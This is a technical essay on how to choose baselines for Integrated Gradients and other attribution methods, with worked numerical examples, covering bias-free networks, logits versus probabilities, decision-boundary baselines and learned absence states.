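In a further experiment, Hesse and colleagues multiplied the ImageNet test photographs by smaller and smaller factors. The accuracy of the ordinary AlexNet fell sharply, while that of the bias-free version didn't change. Because $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for the bias-free network, fading an image shrinks all its logits by the same factor and keeps them in the same order. The probabilities do change, becoming more even as the image fades. With three classes and logits of 8, 4 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.98. Fading the image to a tenth of its strength gives logits of 0.8, 0.4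 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.47. It reaches 1/3 only at the zero input, where all the logits are equal.

### Networks that keep their biases

Most networks in use have biases or something equivalent. Ancona and colleagues remark that the output for a zero input is still often near zero, but they give no figures to support this. They take the near-zero output as a reason to use zero as the baseline, although they call the choice arbitrary.

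The near-zero prediction plausibly comes from small biases. At the zero input, the first layer returns $\text{ReLU}(b_1)$, so everything that follows depends on the biases and how later weights combine them. On a photograph, each first-layer unit adds its bias to a sum over many weighted pixels. If the biases are small compared with those sums, the logits at zero will tend to be small compared with the logits for photographs, though training could produce large biases in any particular network.

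The last layer's biases can make a baseline's prediction near zero for a rare class but far from zero for a common one. If the earlier layers contribute nothing at the zero input, the logits are just these biases, $b_c$. If training has also set $b_c = \log \pi_c$, where $\pi_c$ is the share of training examples in class $c$, softmax returns $\pi_c$. For example, if 95% of the training scans are healthy and 5% show a disease, the network would return 0.95 for "healthy" and 0.05 for "disease" on a blank scan. The blank scan would then be a reasonable near-zero baseline for explaining a confident prediction of disease, but not for explaining a prediction of "healthy". Networks don't have to learn these biases, since training rarely includes blank inputs.

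### Root points in Taylor decomposition

The idea of comparing an input with a point where the output is zero predates IG. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, consider a function that is never negative and measures how much of some object an image contains. Zero means that the object is absent. They choose a root point $\tilde{x}$, meaning an image for which $F(\tilde{x}) = 0$, and expand the function around it:

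$$F(x) = F(\tilde{x}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}} (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) + \varepsilon$$

The first term is zero by the choice of $\tilde{x}$. Each term of the sum is the attribution of one pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear approximation. If $\varepsilon$ is small, the attributions approximately add up to the output. A root point is a baseline with a score of exactly zero, chosen for the same reason that Sundararajan and colleagues later gave for preferring a near-zero baseline.

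Finding a good root point is difficult. For a photograph of a building, the ideal root point would be the same photograph with the building blurred and the trees and sky left alone. Montavon and colleagues formalise this as the nearest point to $x$ at which $F$ is zero. The search can be slow, and it may fail because the function has a complicated shape. In their experiment they instead used the nearest point that scored less than 10% of what the input scored, which is a near-zero baseline rather than a true root.

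Their main method avoids this search. It works backwards through the network one layer at a time and constrains the biases to guarantee that a root exists. For example, a network might have hidden units that compute $\max(0, \sum_i w_{ij} x_i + b_j)$ and an output that sums them. If no $b_j$ is positive, every unit returns $\max(0, b_j) = 0$ at the zero input, so the output is also zero. The same reasoning applies to any number of ReLU layers. This condition is weaker than having no biases, because it allows negative ones.

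In one experiment, a network with 400 hidden units was trained on images of two handwritten digits side by side to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Its biases were kept at or below zero throughout training, which guaranteed that it would output 0 for the zero vector. Pixels ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, so the zero vector was a uniform dark grey image.

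In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) recommended forcing biases to be zero or negative when training a network that will be explained with a closely related method. They also showed that in a bias-free ReLU network, one can choose a root point arbitrarily close to zero, on the line from zero to the input, and that the attributions then reduce to gradient times input. Four years later, Hesse and colleagues derived the same formula from IG.

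Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that a point with a score of zero isn't necessarily usable for a Taylor expansion. Their counterexample is a layer whose biases are all −1. At the zero input, every unit is inactive, so both the output and the gradient are zero. A one-variable version is $F(x) = \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $x = 3$, where the output is 2. Expanding around zero gives an attribution of $0 \times 3 = 0$ and leaves the entire output in the remainder $\varepsilon$. IG with the same baseline attributes the full output to $x$, because the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, which averages to 2/3 and gives $3 \times 2/3 = 2$.

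A Taylor expansion, by contrast, uses the gradient at a single point. Sixt and Landgraf show that, in a ReLU network, the root point must therefore lie in the same linear region as the input, where the gradient is constant. They tested four common rules for picking root points on a small, untrained three-layer network with 1,000 random inputs, and none met this requirement for every input. Under one rule, only 38.7% of the root points had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% produced the same output as the input, so they couldn't be used to explain that output at all.

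They also argue that there is no principled way to choose among root points, and that if the choice may vary with the input, the theory can be used to justify any explanation. The requirement about linear regions doesn't apply to IG, but its users face a similar choice because many inputs can score near zero.

### When zero isn't black

The proof for bias-free networks concerns the zero vector, while Sundararajan and colleagues' claim concerns the black image. These are the same only if the network's inputs represent black as zero, and many don't. Ancona and colleagues scaled the pixels in their image experiments to run from −1 to 1, which makes the zero vector a mid-grey image. For their handwritten digits, this grey is halfway between the background and the pen stroke. Their remark about outputs near zero therefore refers to a grey image rather than a black one.

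ImageNet preprocessing commonly subtracts each colour channel's mean and divides by the channel's standard deviation. The zero vector is then a greyish image of the average colour, and a black pixel becomes roughly (−2.1, −2.0, −1.8). A bias-free network returns zero logits for the grey image, but its logits for an all-black image can take any value.

Subtracting an average from the input adds a bias. If the first layer receives $x - \mu$ instead of $x$, it computes $W(x - \mu) = Wx - W\mu$, which is the same as a layer with bias $-W\mu$ applied to the original pixels $x$. Whether a network "has biases" therefore depends partly on how its input is encoded.

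Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, used this fact to test attribution methods. They took a network for handwritten digits with pixels between 0 and 1, and made a second network for the same images with pixels shifted to between −1 and 0, changing only the first-layer biases to compensate. The two networks have the same outputs and gradients for every image. Yet IG with a zero baseline produced different attributions, because zero means black in the first network and white in the second. The attributions agreed when the baseline was a black image in both networks, coded as 0 in the first and −1 in the second. Gradient times input also changed with the shift, since it has an implicit baseline of zero.

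The effect appears even with a single pixel $x$. Let the first network compute $2x$, and let the second receive $u = x - 1$ and compute $2u + 2$. For a pixel with $x = 0.8$, both return 1.6. With a zero baseline, the pixel's attribution is 1.6 in the first network but −0.4 in the second, where $u$ is −0.2. The baseline score is 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, so completeness holds in both. Setting the baseline to zeros in code may therefore not produce the picture the programmer has in mind. One should choose the picture first and then preprocess it the same way as the input.

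### Normalisation layers and position embeddings

Many networks include normalisation layers, which rescale internal values to keep them in a steady range. These layers affect the argument in two ways, depending on their type.

Batch normalisation, which the standard ResNet uses, subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation. Both numbers are fixed when the trained network makes predictions, so the layer multiplies its input by one constant and adds another. It therefore supplies a bias even if every other layer has none.

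Layer normalisation, common in transformers, computes the average and spread afresh from each input. A simplified version without the average is

$$N(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x^2) + \varepsilon}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is now a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. At $x = 0$ this returns zero, so a bias-free network with such layers can still have zero logits at the zero input. But the layer removes almost all information about the size of its input, so the logits no longer shrink in proportion as the input fades.

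Suppose that the mean square of $x$ is 1, that $\varepsilon$ is 0.00001, and that the score is a weighted sum of the normalised values. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero to $x$, the score is very nearly $\alpha / \sqrt{\alpha^2 + \varepsilon}$ of its final value. An input at only 1% of full strength ($\alpha = 0.01$) therefore already has about 95% of the final score. This is an extreme case of a short steep stretch, so IG with 100 evenly spaced points, using the usual formula, would compute attributions that sum to only about 11% of the output, even though the baseline score is exactly zero.

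Transformers process a sentence as a set of word vectors, or an image as a set of patches, with no built-in information about their order. Many models therefore add a position embedding, a list of learned or fixed numbers for each place in the sequence. Setting the word vectors to zero leaves the position embeddings in place, so the next layer receives a non-zero input even in a network with no biases. The position embeddings thus affect the baseline score in the same way as first-layer biases. One could set them to zero as well, but IG would then attribute some of the change in score to the positions, which may not be what the user wanted to explain.

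The architectural proof does not apply to a transformer with biases, layer normalisation and position embeddings, but the counting argument still does, because it requires only a softmax over many classes. A language model with tens of thousands of possible next words will give nearly all of them a tiny probability on any input, including a meaningless one. The user has to check whether the word being explained is among them.

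### Zero embeddings in text models

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues justify the baseline differently. They recommend the all-zero embedding, though they acknowledge that it isn't a valid text input because no word has it as its vector. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a completely unimportant word would, in the limit, have a zero vector. The zero baseline then represents a sentence made up of completely unimportant words.

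They support this with experience rather than data, saying that the zero vector worked well. The mechanism is believable under certain conditions. A word that doesn't affect the output has a gradient near zero, so the training examples hardly move its vector. With weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, that vector will drift towards zero; otherwise it will stay close to its random starting value. A rare word also gets few updates, so it can end up with a short vector even if it matters a great deal in the sentences where it occurs.

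The argument also concerns the importance of words, which isn't the same as the network's score. A sentence of unimportant words gives the network no evidence, but the network still has to return a score. Sundararajan and colleagues used the zero embedding with a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. Their printed examples involve four types: a number, a string of text, a date, and yes or no. If the network were undecided among those four, each would get 0.25, which isn't near zero. A near-zero score is far more likely in their translation system, which chooses among a large number of word pieces, but the number of alternatives would explain that without short vectors.

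Normalisation weakens the argument further. In transformer language models such as BERT, a normalisation layer rescales the sum of the word and position embeddings to the usual size before any other processing. When a word's vector is short, the rest of the network therefore receives mostly the enlarged position embedding, not a small signal.

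## Should the baseline prediction be near zero or neutral, and on which scale?

Sundararajan and colleagues describe a good baseline as an input "where the prediction is neutral" when they define attribution, and as one that scores near zero when they discuss completeness. They give the black image as the example both times. The two descriptions can agree for a classifier with many classes, but they conflict when there are only two. Both also depend on whether the score is a probability or a logit.

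### Neutral and near-zero predictions

A neutral prediction favours no class, so it gives each of $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$, which is near zero for 1,000 classes but not for two.

Even with 1,000 classes, a near-zero prediction differs from a neutral one, because near zero refers to the score of one class and neutral to the scores of all classes. The black image that favoured "spotlight" earlier is a near-zero baseline for photographs of fireboats, but its prediction isn't neutral.

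In a two-class softmax the probabilities are $p$ and $1-p$, so one of them is at least 0.5 on any input. No baseline can be near zero for both classes. Since one probability falls exactly as fast as the other rises, their gradients are opposite, and the IG attributions for one class are the negatives of those for the other. (With more classes, each feature's attributions still add up to zero across the classes.)

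Suppose the earlier model, $F(a,b) = \text{sigmoid}(4a + 2b - 4)$, gives the probability that a bank should approve a loan, so $1 - F$ is the probability that it should reject the loan. The baseline $(0,0)$ scores 0.018 for approval and therefore 0.982 for rejection. For the applicant $(1,1)$, the attributions for rejection are −0.575 and −0.288, the negatives of the earlier attributions.

The applicant $(0.2, 0.2)$ has a rejection score of 0.943. The two attributions for rejection are small negative numbers that sum to 0.943 − 0.982, or −0.039. They don't explain the rejection, because the baseline applicant has an even higher rejection score, 0.982. To account for most of the 0.943, we would need a baseline applicant whose rejection score is near zero.

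### Probability or logit?

The near-zero advice of Sundararajan and colleagues concerns probabilities, so anyone who explains logits instead has to check the baseline again on that scale.

In the loan model the logit is $4a + 2b - 4$, which is −4 at the baseline $(0,0)$ and 2 at the input $(1,1)$. Because the logit is linear, the attributions are 4 and 2. They sum to 6, the difference between the two logits, as completeness requires. But the logit at the input is only 2, so we can't read the attributions as shares of it, even though $(0,0)$ is a good near-zero baseline for the probability.

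In a two-class model, a baseline with a near-zero probability has a logit far from zero, and lowering the probability moves the logit further away. A probability of 0.001 corresponds to a logit of about −6.9, and 0.000001 to about −13.8. The logit is zero where the probability is 0.5, which is on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two classes tie. The baseline $(1,0)$ is on this boundary. Its attributions on the logit scale are 0 and 2, which sum to the whole output, but its attributions on the probability scale leave out 57% of the output.

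The scale can also change which feature comes first. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}$$

where $z$ is the logit. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at the decision boundary but only about 0.018 at a probability of 0.018. IG on probabilities therefore gives most weight to the stretch of the path where the model is undecided. Consider a model with the logit

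$$z = -8 + 6\min(2a, 1) + 4\max(2b - 1, 0)$$

On the way from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, feature $a$ first raises the logit from −8 to −2, and then $b$ raises it from −2 to 2. The logit attributions are therefore 6 for $a$ and 4 for $b$. The probability rises from 0.0003 to 0.119 in the first half and from 0.119 to 0.881 in the second, so the probability attributions are 0.119 for $a$ and 0.762 for $b$. Both sets of attributions are correct. Feature $a$ moves the prediction from nearly impossible to unlikely, which is a large change in the logit but a small one in the probability.

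There are reasonable arguments for explaining either probabilities or logits. Probabilities saturate, so features share a fixed amount of credit. For $\text{sigmoid}(a+b)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the attribution of $a$ is 0.5 at the input $(10, 0)$ but only 0.25 at $(10, 10)$, although $a$ adds 10 to the logit in both cases. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain logits.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue for using probabilities rather than logits with IG. Training compares the network's probabilities with the correct labels, so they regard the probabilities as the intended output and the logits as an intermediate step. For a correctly classified input, the gradient of the correct class's probability is enough to work out how a feature affects the training loss, whereas logits require the gradients for every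 class. Gradients of probabilities vanish when the network is confident, which is the usual objection to using them, but Lerma and Lucas think this matters less for IG because it collects gradients from the whole path.

Lerma and Lucas also suggest trying the logarithm of the probability. A near-zero baseline makes no sense on that scale, because a log-probability of zero means a probability of 1, so the model would be certain that the baseline belongs to the class.

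Experiments haven't settled the matter. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods that integrate gradients did better when explaining logits, contrary to what Lerma and Lucas recommend. It also notes that published methods rarely make clear whether they explain logits or probabilities, so the methods' results are hard to compare and a reader can't tell whether "near zero" was the right check.

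### Why a zero logit has no fixed meaning with softmax

In a model with one sigmoid output, a logit of zero always means a probability of 0.5. In a softmax model with several logits it has no such meaning, because adding the same number $t$ to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k + t}} = \frac{e^t e^{z_c}}{e^t \sum_k e^{z_k}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

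Suppose a three-class network returns logits of 0, 0 and 0 for the baseline and 5, 1 and 0 for a photograph. A second network returns 3, 3 and 3 for the baseline and 8, 4 and 3 for the photograph. The two networks give identical probabilities for both inputs, but the baseline's logits are zero only in the first network. The attributions for the first class sum to 5 in both networks, which is the photograph's entire logit for that class in the first network but only 62.5% of it in the second.

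The added number can also depend on the input. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add an arbitrary function $g(x)$ to every logit. This leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged but adds the gradient of $g$ to the gradient of each logit. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". If $g$ is ten times the value of one corner pixel, that pixel gains a large attribution for every class, although the predicted probabilities don't change. If $g$ is minus the logit of the class being explained, that logit and all its attributions become zero for every input.

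This is a problem for IG in particular. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to satisfy Implementation Invariance, meaning two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get the same attributions. Two networks with equal probabilities for all inputs do get the same attributions when IG is applied to the probabilities, but they can get different ones when it is applied to a single logit.

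*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on the image classifier VGG19. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heatmaps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever the predicted class. Heatmaps computed from probabilities didn't change. The alteration was deliberate, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar.

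Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients usually look sensible when they could be arbitrary. They hypothesize that a logit also reflects how typical the image is of its class, as if the classifier contained a rough model of such images. When they trained networks to strengthen this implicit model, the gradients became more explanatory. If they are right, a logit attribution may partly describe what makes a photograph a typical picture of an elephant, rather than what made the network prefer "elephant" to other classes.

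The difference between two logits avoids the problem, since anything added to both cancels:

$$(z_c + g) - (z_k + g) = z_c - z_k = \log\frac{p_c}{p_k}$$

A value of zero now always means that the network assigns classes $c$ and $k$ equal probability. Another remedy is to subtract, for each feature, its average contribution over all classes, as Shrikumar and colleagues do. Whatever $g$ adds to a feature's contribution is the same for every class, so subtracting the average removes it. A third possibility is to use the log-odds of the class against all the others, $\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$, which depends only on the class's probability. It is zero when $p_c = 0.5$, however many classes there are, and about −6.9 for a neutral prediction over 1,000 classes.

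### Baselines on the decision boundary

Many models exist to support a yes-or-no decision, and their users care less about the score itself than about which side of a threshold it falls on. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) build the baseline around this threshold in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*. They call a value $\alpha$ neutral if the decision depends on whether the prediction is above or below it. They argue that, for someone making a decision, missing information means a prediction that leaves the decision open.

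The neutral value therefore depends on how the model is used and needn't be 0.5. If a lender turns down anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 0.2, the neutral value is 0.2. For an applicant with a predicted risk of 0.65, attributions from a baseline with a prediction of 0.2 sum to 0.45, the amount by which her risk exceeds the threshold. A feature with a positive attribution pushed her towards refusal.

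But a model with several continuous features usually has infinitely many inputs at the threshold. In the loan model, these inputs form the line $4a + 2b = 4$. The table gives IG attributions of the logit at the input $(1,1)$ for four baselines on this line.

| Baseline | How it was chosen | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Keep $a$ and lower $b$ | 0 | 2 |
| (0.5, 1) | Keep $b$ and lower $a$ | 2 | 0 |
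| (2/3, 2/3) | Same percentile for both features | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Nearest point to the input | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Every baseline has a logit of exactly zero, and every pair of attributions sums to the output of 2. Like a near-zero score, a neutral baseline prediction determines the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided between the features.

Izzo and colleagues narrow the choice with what they call fair baselines, which put every feature at an equally favourable point of its own distribution. A feature that raises the output takes its $p$-th percentile value, and one that lowers the output takes its $(100-p)$-th. For example, a fair baseline might combine an income at the 40th percentile with debts at the 60th. As $p$ goes from 0 to 100, the output of a single-layer network moves continuously from its lowest value to its highest, so it must equal $\alpha$ somewhere.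 If $a$ and $b$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fair baselines in the loan model are the points where $a = b$, and the neutral one is $(2/3, 2/3)$.

This proof covers a single layer. For deeper networks, the method splits the network into many single-layer pieces and searches backwards from the output. This produces a collection of baselines, each feeding its own copy of part of the network, so no single applicant represents the neutral case. The computation needed for the search also grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

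They tested the method with Shapley values on 100 synthetic datasets and a small balanced sample of credit-card clients, using 0.5 as the neutral value. When they replaced features with baseline values, only the neutral baseline brought the model's average confidence steadily down to zero on both kinds of data. Reaching zero was expected, because they chose a baseline at which the model has no confidence. A second test measured how much accuracy fell when they replaced the highest-ranked features with their averages and retrained the model. The neutral baseline did best on the credit data, but averaging over baselines drawn from the training data did best on the synthetic data, followed by the zero baseline. The neutral baseline's main advantage is therefore that it gives the total a clear meaning, since it did not consistently rank features better.

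Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, go further and say that a baseline lies on the decision boundary by definition. They look for one with a procedure called Informed Baseline Search, for models with two classes:

1. Start from a data point and compute its probability.
2. Pick a random example of the class that is currently losing.
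3. Move towards that example by a fraction equal to the distance between the probability and 0.5. A point with a probability of 0.9 moves 40% of the way.
4. Repeat until the probability is close enough to 0.5.

An optional factor shrinks the steps to keep the search from cycling. The proof that the search halts shows that it can finish only at the boundary, but shrinking steps could still make it stall before it gets there.

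Morasso and colleagues recommend using whichever of the boundary points found is nearest to the input, provided that it lies within the range of the data. A path from a distant boundary point may cross the boundary again on its way to the input, and IG would then mix gradients from different parts of the boundary. They also expect the nearest point to give only positive attributions. The output rises fastest from that point in the direction of the input, so each feature's change initially raises the output. In a curved model, the gradient can turn further along the path, so some attributions may still be negative.

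The rule has side effects. In the loan model, the weight of $a$ is twice that of $b$, but $a$ gets four times the attribution because it also differs twice as much between the input and the nearest boundary point. Changing a feature's units changes which point is nearest. If every attribution is positive, the explanation contains no evidence against the decision.

All of their experiments used synthetic data. They compared the boundary points with those from two existing methods on patterns with two or three features and on 2,500 simulated brain images. The agreement between the methods is good evidence that the search can find the boundary, but much weaker evidence that baselines on the boundary give better explanations of real data.

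### Neutral predictions with many classes

With more than two classes, the natural neutral prediction gives them all the same probability. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes searching for an input that comes as close to this as possible. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction is spread:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when each of the $K$ classes has probability $1/K$. Gradient ascent on the input finds a baseline whose prediction has high entropy, and the same baseline is then used for every prediction of that model.

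Tan objects that "neutral" is ambiguous, because an input can be uninformative to people, to the model, or relative to the dataset. A black image looks empty to people, but it is informative to a network that classifies images as black or white. The maximum-entropy baseline is neutral for the model, though it may not look empty to people.

On small artificial datasets, where only certain features determined the label, the baselines whose IG attributions best matched the correct ones were close to those with the highest entropy. For handwritten digits the correct attributions weren't available, so Tan combined the outputs of several attribution methods as a substitute. The best baseline almost coincided with the entropy maximum in two networks. In two others, where the maximum was far from zero, the best baselines moved toward it but didn't match it exactly. This supports the idea, but attributions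 can agree with other methods and still be wrong. Zero lies exactly at the entropy maximum in a bias-free ReLU network, and Tan also concludes that zero works as a baseline when it lies near that maximum.

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses the same reference but doesn't choose a baseline input in advance. It specifies only the target prediction, a probability of $1/C$ for each of $C$ classes. Starting from the photograph, the method changes the image step by step so that the model's prediction approximately follows a shortest path to this target. The square roots of the probabilities lie on a sphere, and the path is an arc of a great circle on it. The method adds up gradients along the way and reverses the sign at the end, so that the attributions describe the change from the final image to the photograph.

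For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the target of 0.001 per class is both neutral and near zero as a probability. But FRInGe attributes the class's logit rather than its probability, and equal probabilities mean equal logits, which aren't necessarily zero. The attributions therefore sum to the class's logit for the photograph minus its logit for the final image. This is true, up to integration error, even if the search stops before the prediction becomes uniform, so Martino and Tschiatschek separately report how far the final prediction is from uniform.

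A faster version, FRInGe-B, groups all the other classes together and uses a target probability of $1/C$ for the class being explained and $1 - 1/C$ for the rest. With 1,000 classes, these are 0.001 and 0.999, so the target is near zero for the explained class but far from an even split between that class and the rest.

FRInGe had the best average score on five of six ImageNet networks for how well the size of the attributions matches changes in the model's confidence. A method that gradually blurs the image did better on the standard tests of adding and deleting pixels. FRInGe also differs from ordinary IG in its path and in how it smooths the images, so these results don't isolate the benefit of a neutral reference.

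### Baselines from a rival class

Sometimes we want to know why the network chose one particular class over another. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2020) gives the example of a classifier for apples, oranges and bananas. Roundness is a good reason to call something an apple, but not to call it an apple rather than an orange, for which colour would be a better reason.

One could keep a zero baseline and attribute the difference between the two probabilities. Shih and colleagues explain why this tends to fail. The photograph is clearly not an orange, and neither is the black image, so the probability of "orange" is likely to stay near zero along the whole path. Its attributions are then near zero too, and subtracting them changes almost nothing. In their experiments, attributions with a zero baseline varied only slightly with the choice of rival class. Having a near-zero score for both classes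 is exactly what makes the baseline unhelpful here. (The difference between the logits can still change along such a path, because it depends on the ratio of the probabilities.)

They therefore use a realistic baseline that the network assigns to the rival class and that is as close to the input as possible. To explain why an image is a 0 and not a 6, the ideal baseline keeps the C-shaped stroke that both digits share, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The baseline is created by a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The classifier being explained is also used in the training, so the baseline depends on which images that classifier labels as a 6.

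Shih and colleagues tested this on images made by pasting objects onto background scenes, treating each combination as a class. If two classes differ only in the object or only in the scene, the attributions should fall on the part that differs. The table gives the average size of the attributions in the shared region divided by the average size in the differing region, so lower is better.

| Baseline for IG | Classes differ in object | Classes differ in scene | Overall |
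|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.711 | 2.440 | 1.591 |
| Nearest training image of the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 | 0.852 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 | 0.747 |

With a zero baseline, IG concentrated attribution on the object even when both classes had the same object. GANMEX reduced this considerably, but the scene still got slightly less attribution per pixel than the object (a ratio of 1.027). The approach also requires training an image generator, and Shih and colleagues leave open how to make that work for tasks with many classes.

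An image that the network confidently classifies as a 6 normally has a near-zero probability of being a 0. It therefore passes the near-zero check as a baseline for the class "0", and the attributions for an image of a 0 sum to almost the whole probability of that class. But they explain only the differences between the two images, so any stroke the images share gets little or no credit. With two classes, the network confidently assigns every near-zero baseline to the other class, even if the baseline is a blank image.

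### Matching the baseline to the question

Suppose a model looks at a scan and assigns a probability of 0.70 to a malignant tumour, 0.25 to a benign one and 0.05 to healthy tissue. Suppose also that a clinic orders a biopsy whenever the probability of malignancy exceeds 0.10. One could ask three different questions about the prediction "malignant".

| Question | Baseline | Score to attribute | Sum of attributions |
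|---|---|---|---|
| Why this score at all? | An input without content, with a probability of 0.01 for "malignant" | Probability | 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69 |
| Why this side of the decision? | An input at the threshold of 0.10 | Probability | 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 |
| Why this class and not that one? | A similar scan with probabilities of 0.90 for "benign" and 0.05 for "malignant" | Logit of "malignant" minus logit of "benign" | 1.03 − (−2.89) = 3.92 |

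Only the first sum is close to the model's output for "malignant". A visible lump typical of both kinds of tumour could get a large share of that sum, because the lump distinguishes the scan from an input without content. The same lump might get almost nothing in the third row, where the baseline scan also contains it.

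## Is a near-zero prediction enough to make a good baseline?

Inputs with very different contents can all score near zero, and each of them divides the output among the features differently.

### Different baselines with the same score

In the sigmoid example, $F(a,b) = \text{sigmoid}(4a + 2b - 4)$, the baselines $(0,0)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(1,-2)$ all have a logit of −4 and so a score of 0.018. For the input $(1,1)$, the attributions from each baseline sum to 0.863.

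| Baseline | Baseline score | Change in $a$ | Change in $b$ | Attribution of $a$ | Attribution of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.018 | +1 | +1 | 0.575 | 0.288 |
| (−1, 2) | 0.018 | +2 | −1 | 1.150 | −0.288 |
| (1, −2) | 0.018 | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0.863 |

All baselines with this score lie on the line $4a + 2b = 0$, and we can produce any split of the 0.863 by choosing a point on that line.

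If $a$ and $b$ can only take values between 0 and 1, then $(0,0)$ is the only baseline left on that line. But a range of scores counts as near zero. The baselines $(0.25, 0)$ and $(0, 0.5)$ both score 0.047, about 5% of the output. The first gives attributions of 0.500 to $a$ and 0.333 to $b$, and the second gives 0.667 and 0.167.

$F(x') = c$ is a single equation in $n$ unknowns. Wherever the gradient of $F$ isn't zero, the solutions form a surface with $n - 1$ dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, so it can normally vary in 150,527 independent directions without changing the score.

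### An adversarial baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of a bad baseline that passes their own check. Someone makes a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope that brings the network's score for "elephant" to zero. The altered photograph, called an adversarial example, can then serve as a near-zero baseline for a photograph of an elephant, but the attributions may contain traces of the microscope.

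The traces come from the factor $x_i - x_i'$ in the IG formula. Suppose the sky behind the elephant has a brightness of 0.8 everywhere, and the baseline shows a dark microscope tube with a brightness of 0.1 against a wall with a brightness of 0.8. The factor is 0.7 where the tube overlaps the sky and 0 where the wall does, so the outline of the tube appears in the attributions for the sky unless the gradients happen to cancel the difference.

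An unaltered photograph of a microscope would probably do the same, since it is also likely to score near zero for "elephant".

### What counts as an absence of signal?

Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, that the baseline should convey "a complete absence of signal". Any feature visible in the attributions would then come from the input rather than the baseline. They think a black image and an image of noise both qualify, though using a black image as the baseline may show edges more cleanly.

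A noise image contains no object, but it still has a particular value at each pixel, and the factor $x_i - x_i'$ passes that noise into the attributions. A black baseline avoids this problem but fails when dark pixels are themselves evidence. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, describe images of pressure in the oesophagus in which disease can show up as missing pressure waves. Pixel values are low where waves are missing, so an all-zero baseline nearly matches the diseased region and suppresses its attributions.

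With text, the zero embedding is blank, but it isn't a valid input. Deleting the words instead would change the sentence's length and the positions of the remaining words.

When a feature is a measurement, zero is often just another value. A capital gain of zero on a tax record is a fact about the person, and a body temperature of 0 °C is impossible. The average temperature is possible, but it describes a healthy patient rather than one whose temperature nobody took.

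### Learning what absence means to the network

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) use the network's behaviour, rather than the input's appearance, to judge whether a feature is absent. They compute Shapley values by switching features between their baseline and actual values.

They write the output as a sum of effects, each belonging to a group of features that act together. The forehead, eyes and beak of a bird, for example, might raise the score only when all three are present. For two features $p$ and $q$, the joint effect is

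$$U_{pq} = F(\text{both present}) - F(\text{only } p) - F(\text{only } q) + F(\text{neither})$$

where an "absent" feature takes its baseline value. Making a feature absent should remove every effect it takes part in and create no new ones. A poor baseline value removes only some of an effect, and the remainder shows up as extra effects of smaller groups. Ren and colleagues therefore define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest groups with sizeable effects.

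Their example is the function $F = (x_p - 2)(x_q - 3)$, which outputs 1 at the input $(3,4)$. They compare the baselines $(2,3)$ and $(1,1)$, and the table also includes $(2,1)$.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Effect of $p$ alone | Effect of $q$ alone | Joint effect | Shapley value of $p$ | Shapley value of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
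| (1, 1) | 2 | −4 | −3 | 6 | −1 | 0 |

Both $(2,3)$ and $(2,1)$ score exactly zero, so the near-zero check can't distinguish them. Ren and colleagues' criterion selects $(2,3)$, which explains the output with a single effect.

The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features, so counting their effects directly isn't feasible in a large network. The method instead adjusts the baseline values by gradient descent to shrink approximate measures of the effects of small groups. In a test on 100 generated formulas whose correct baseline values were known to be 0 or 1, about 98% of the learned values were closer to the correct number than to the wrong one, whether learning started from 0, 0.5 or 1.

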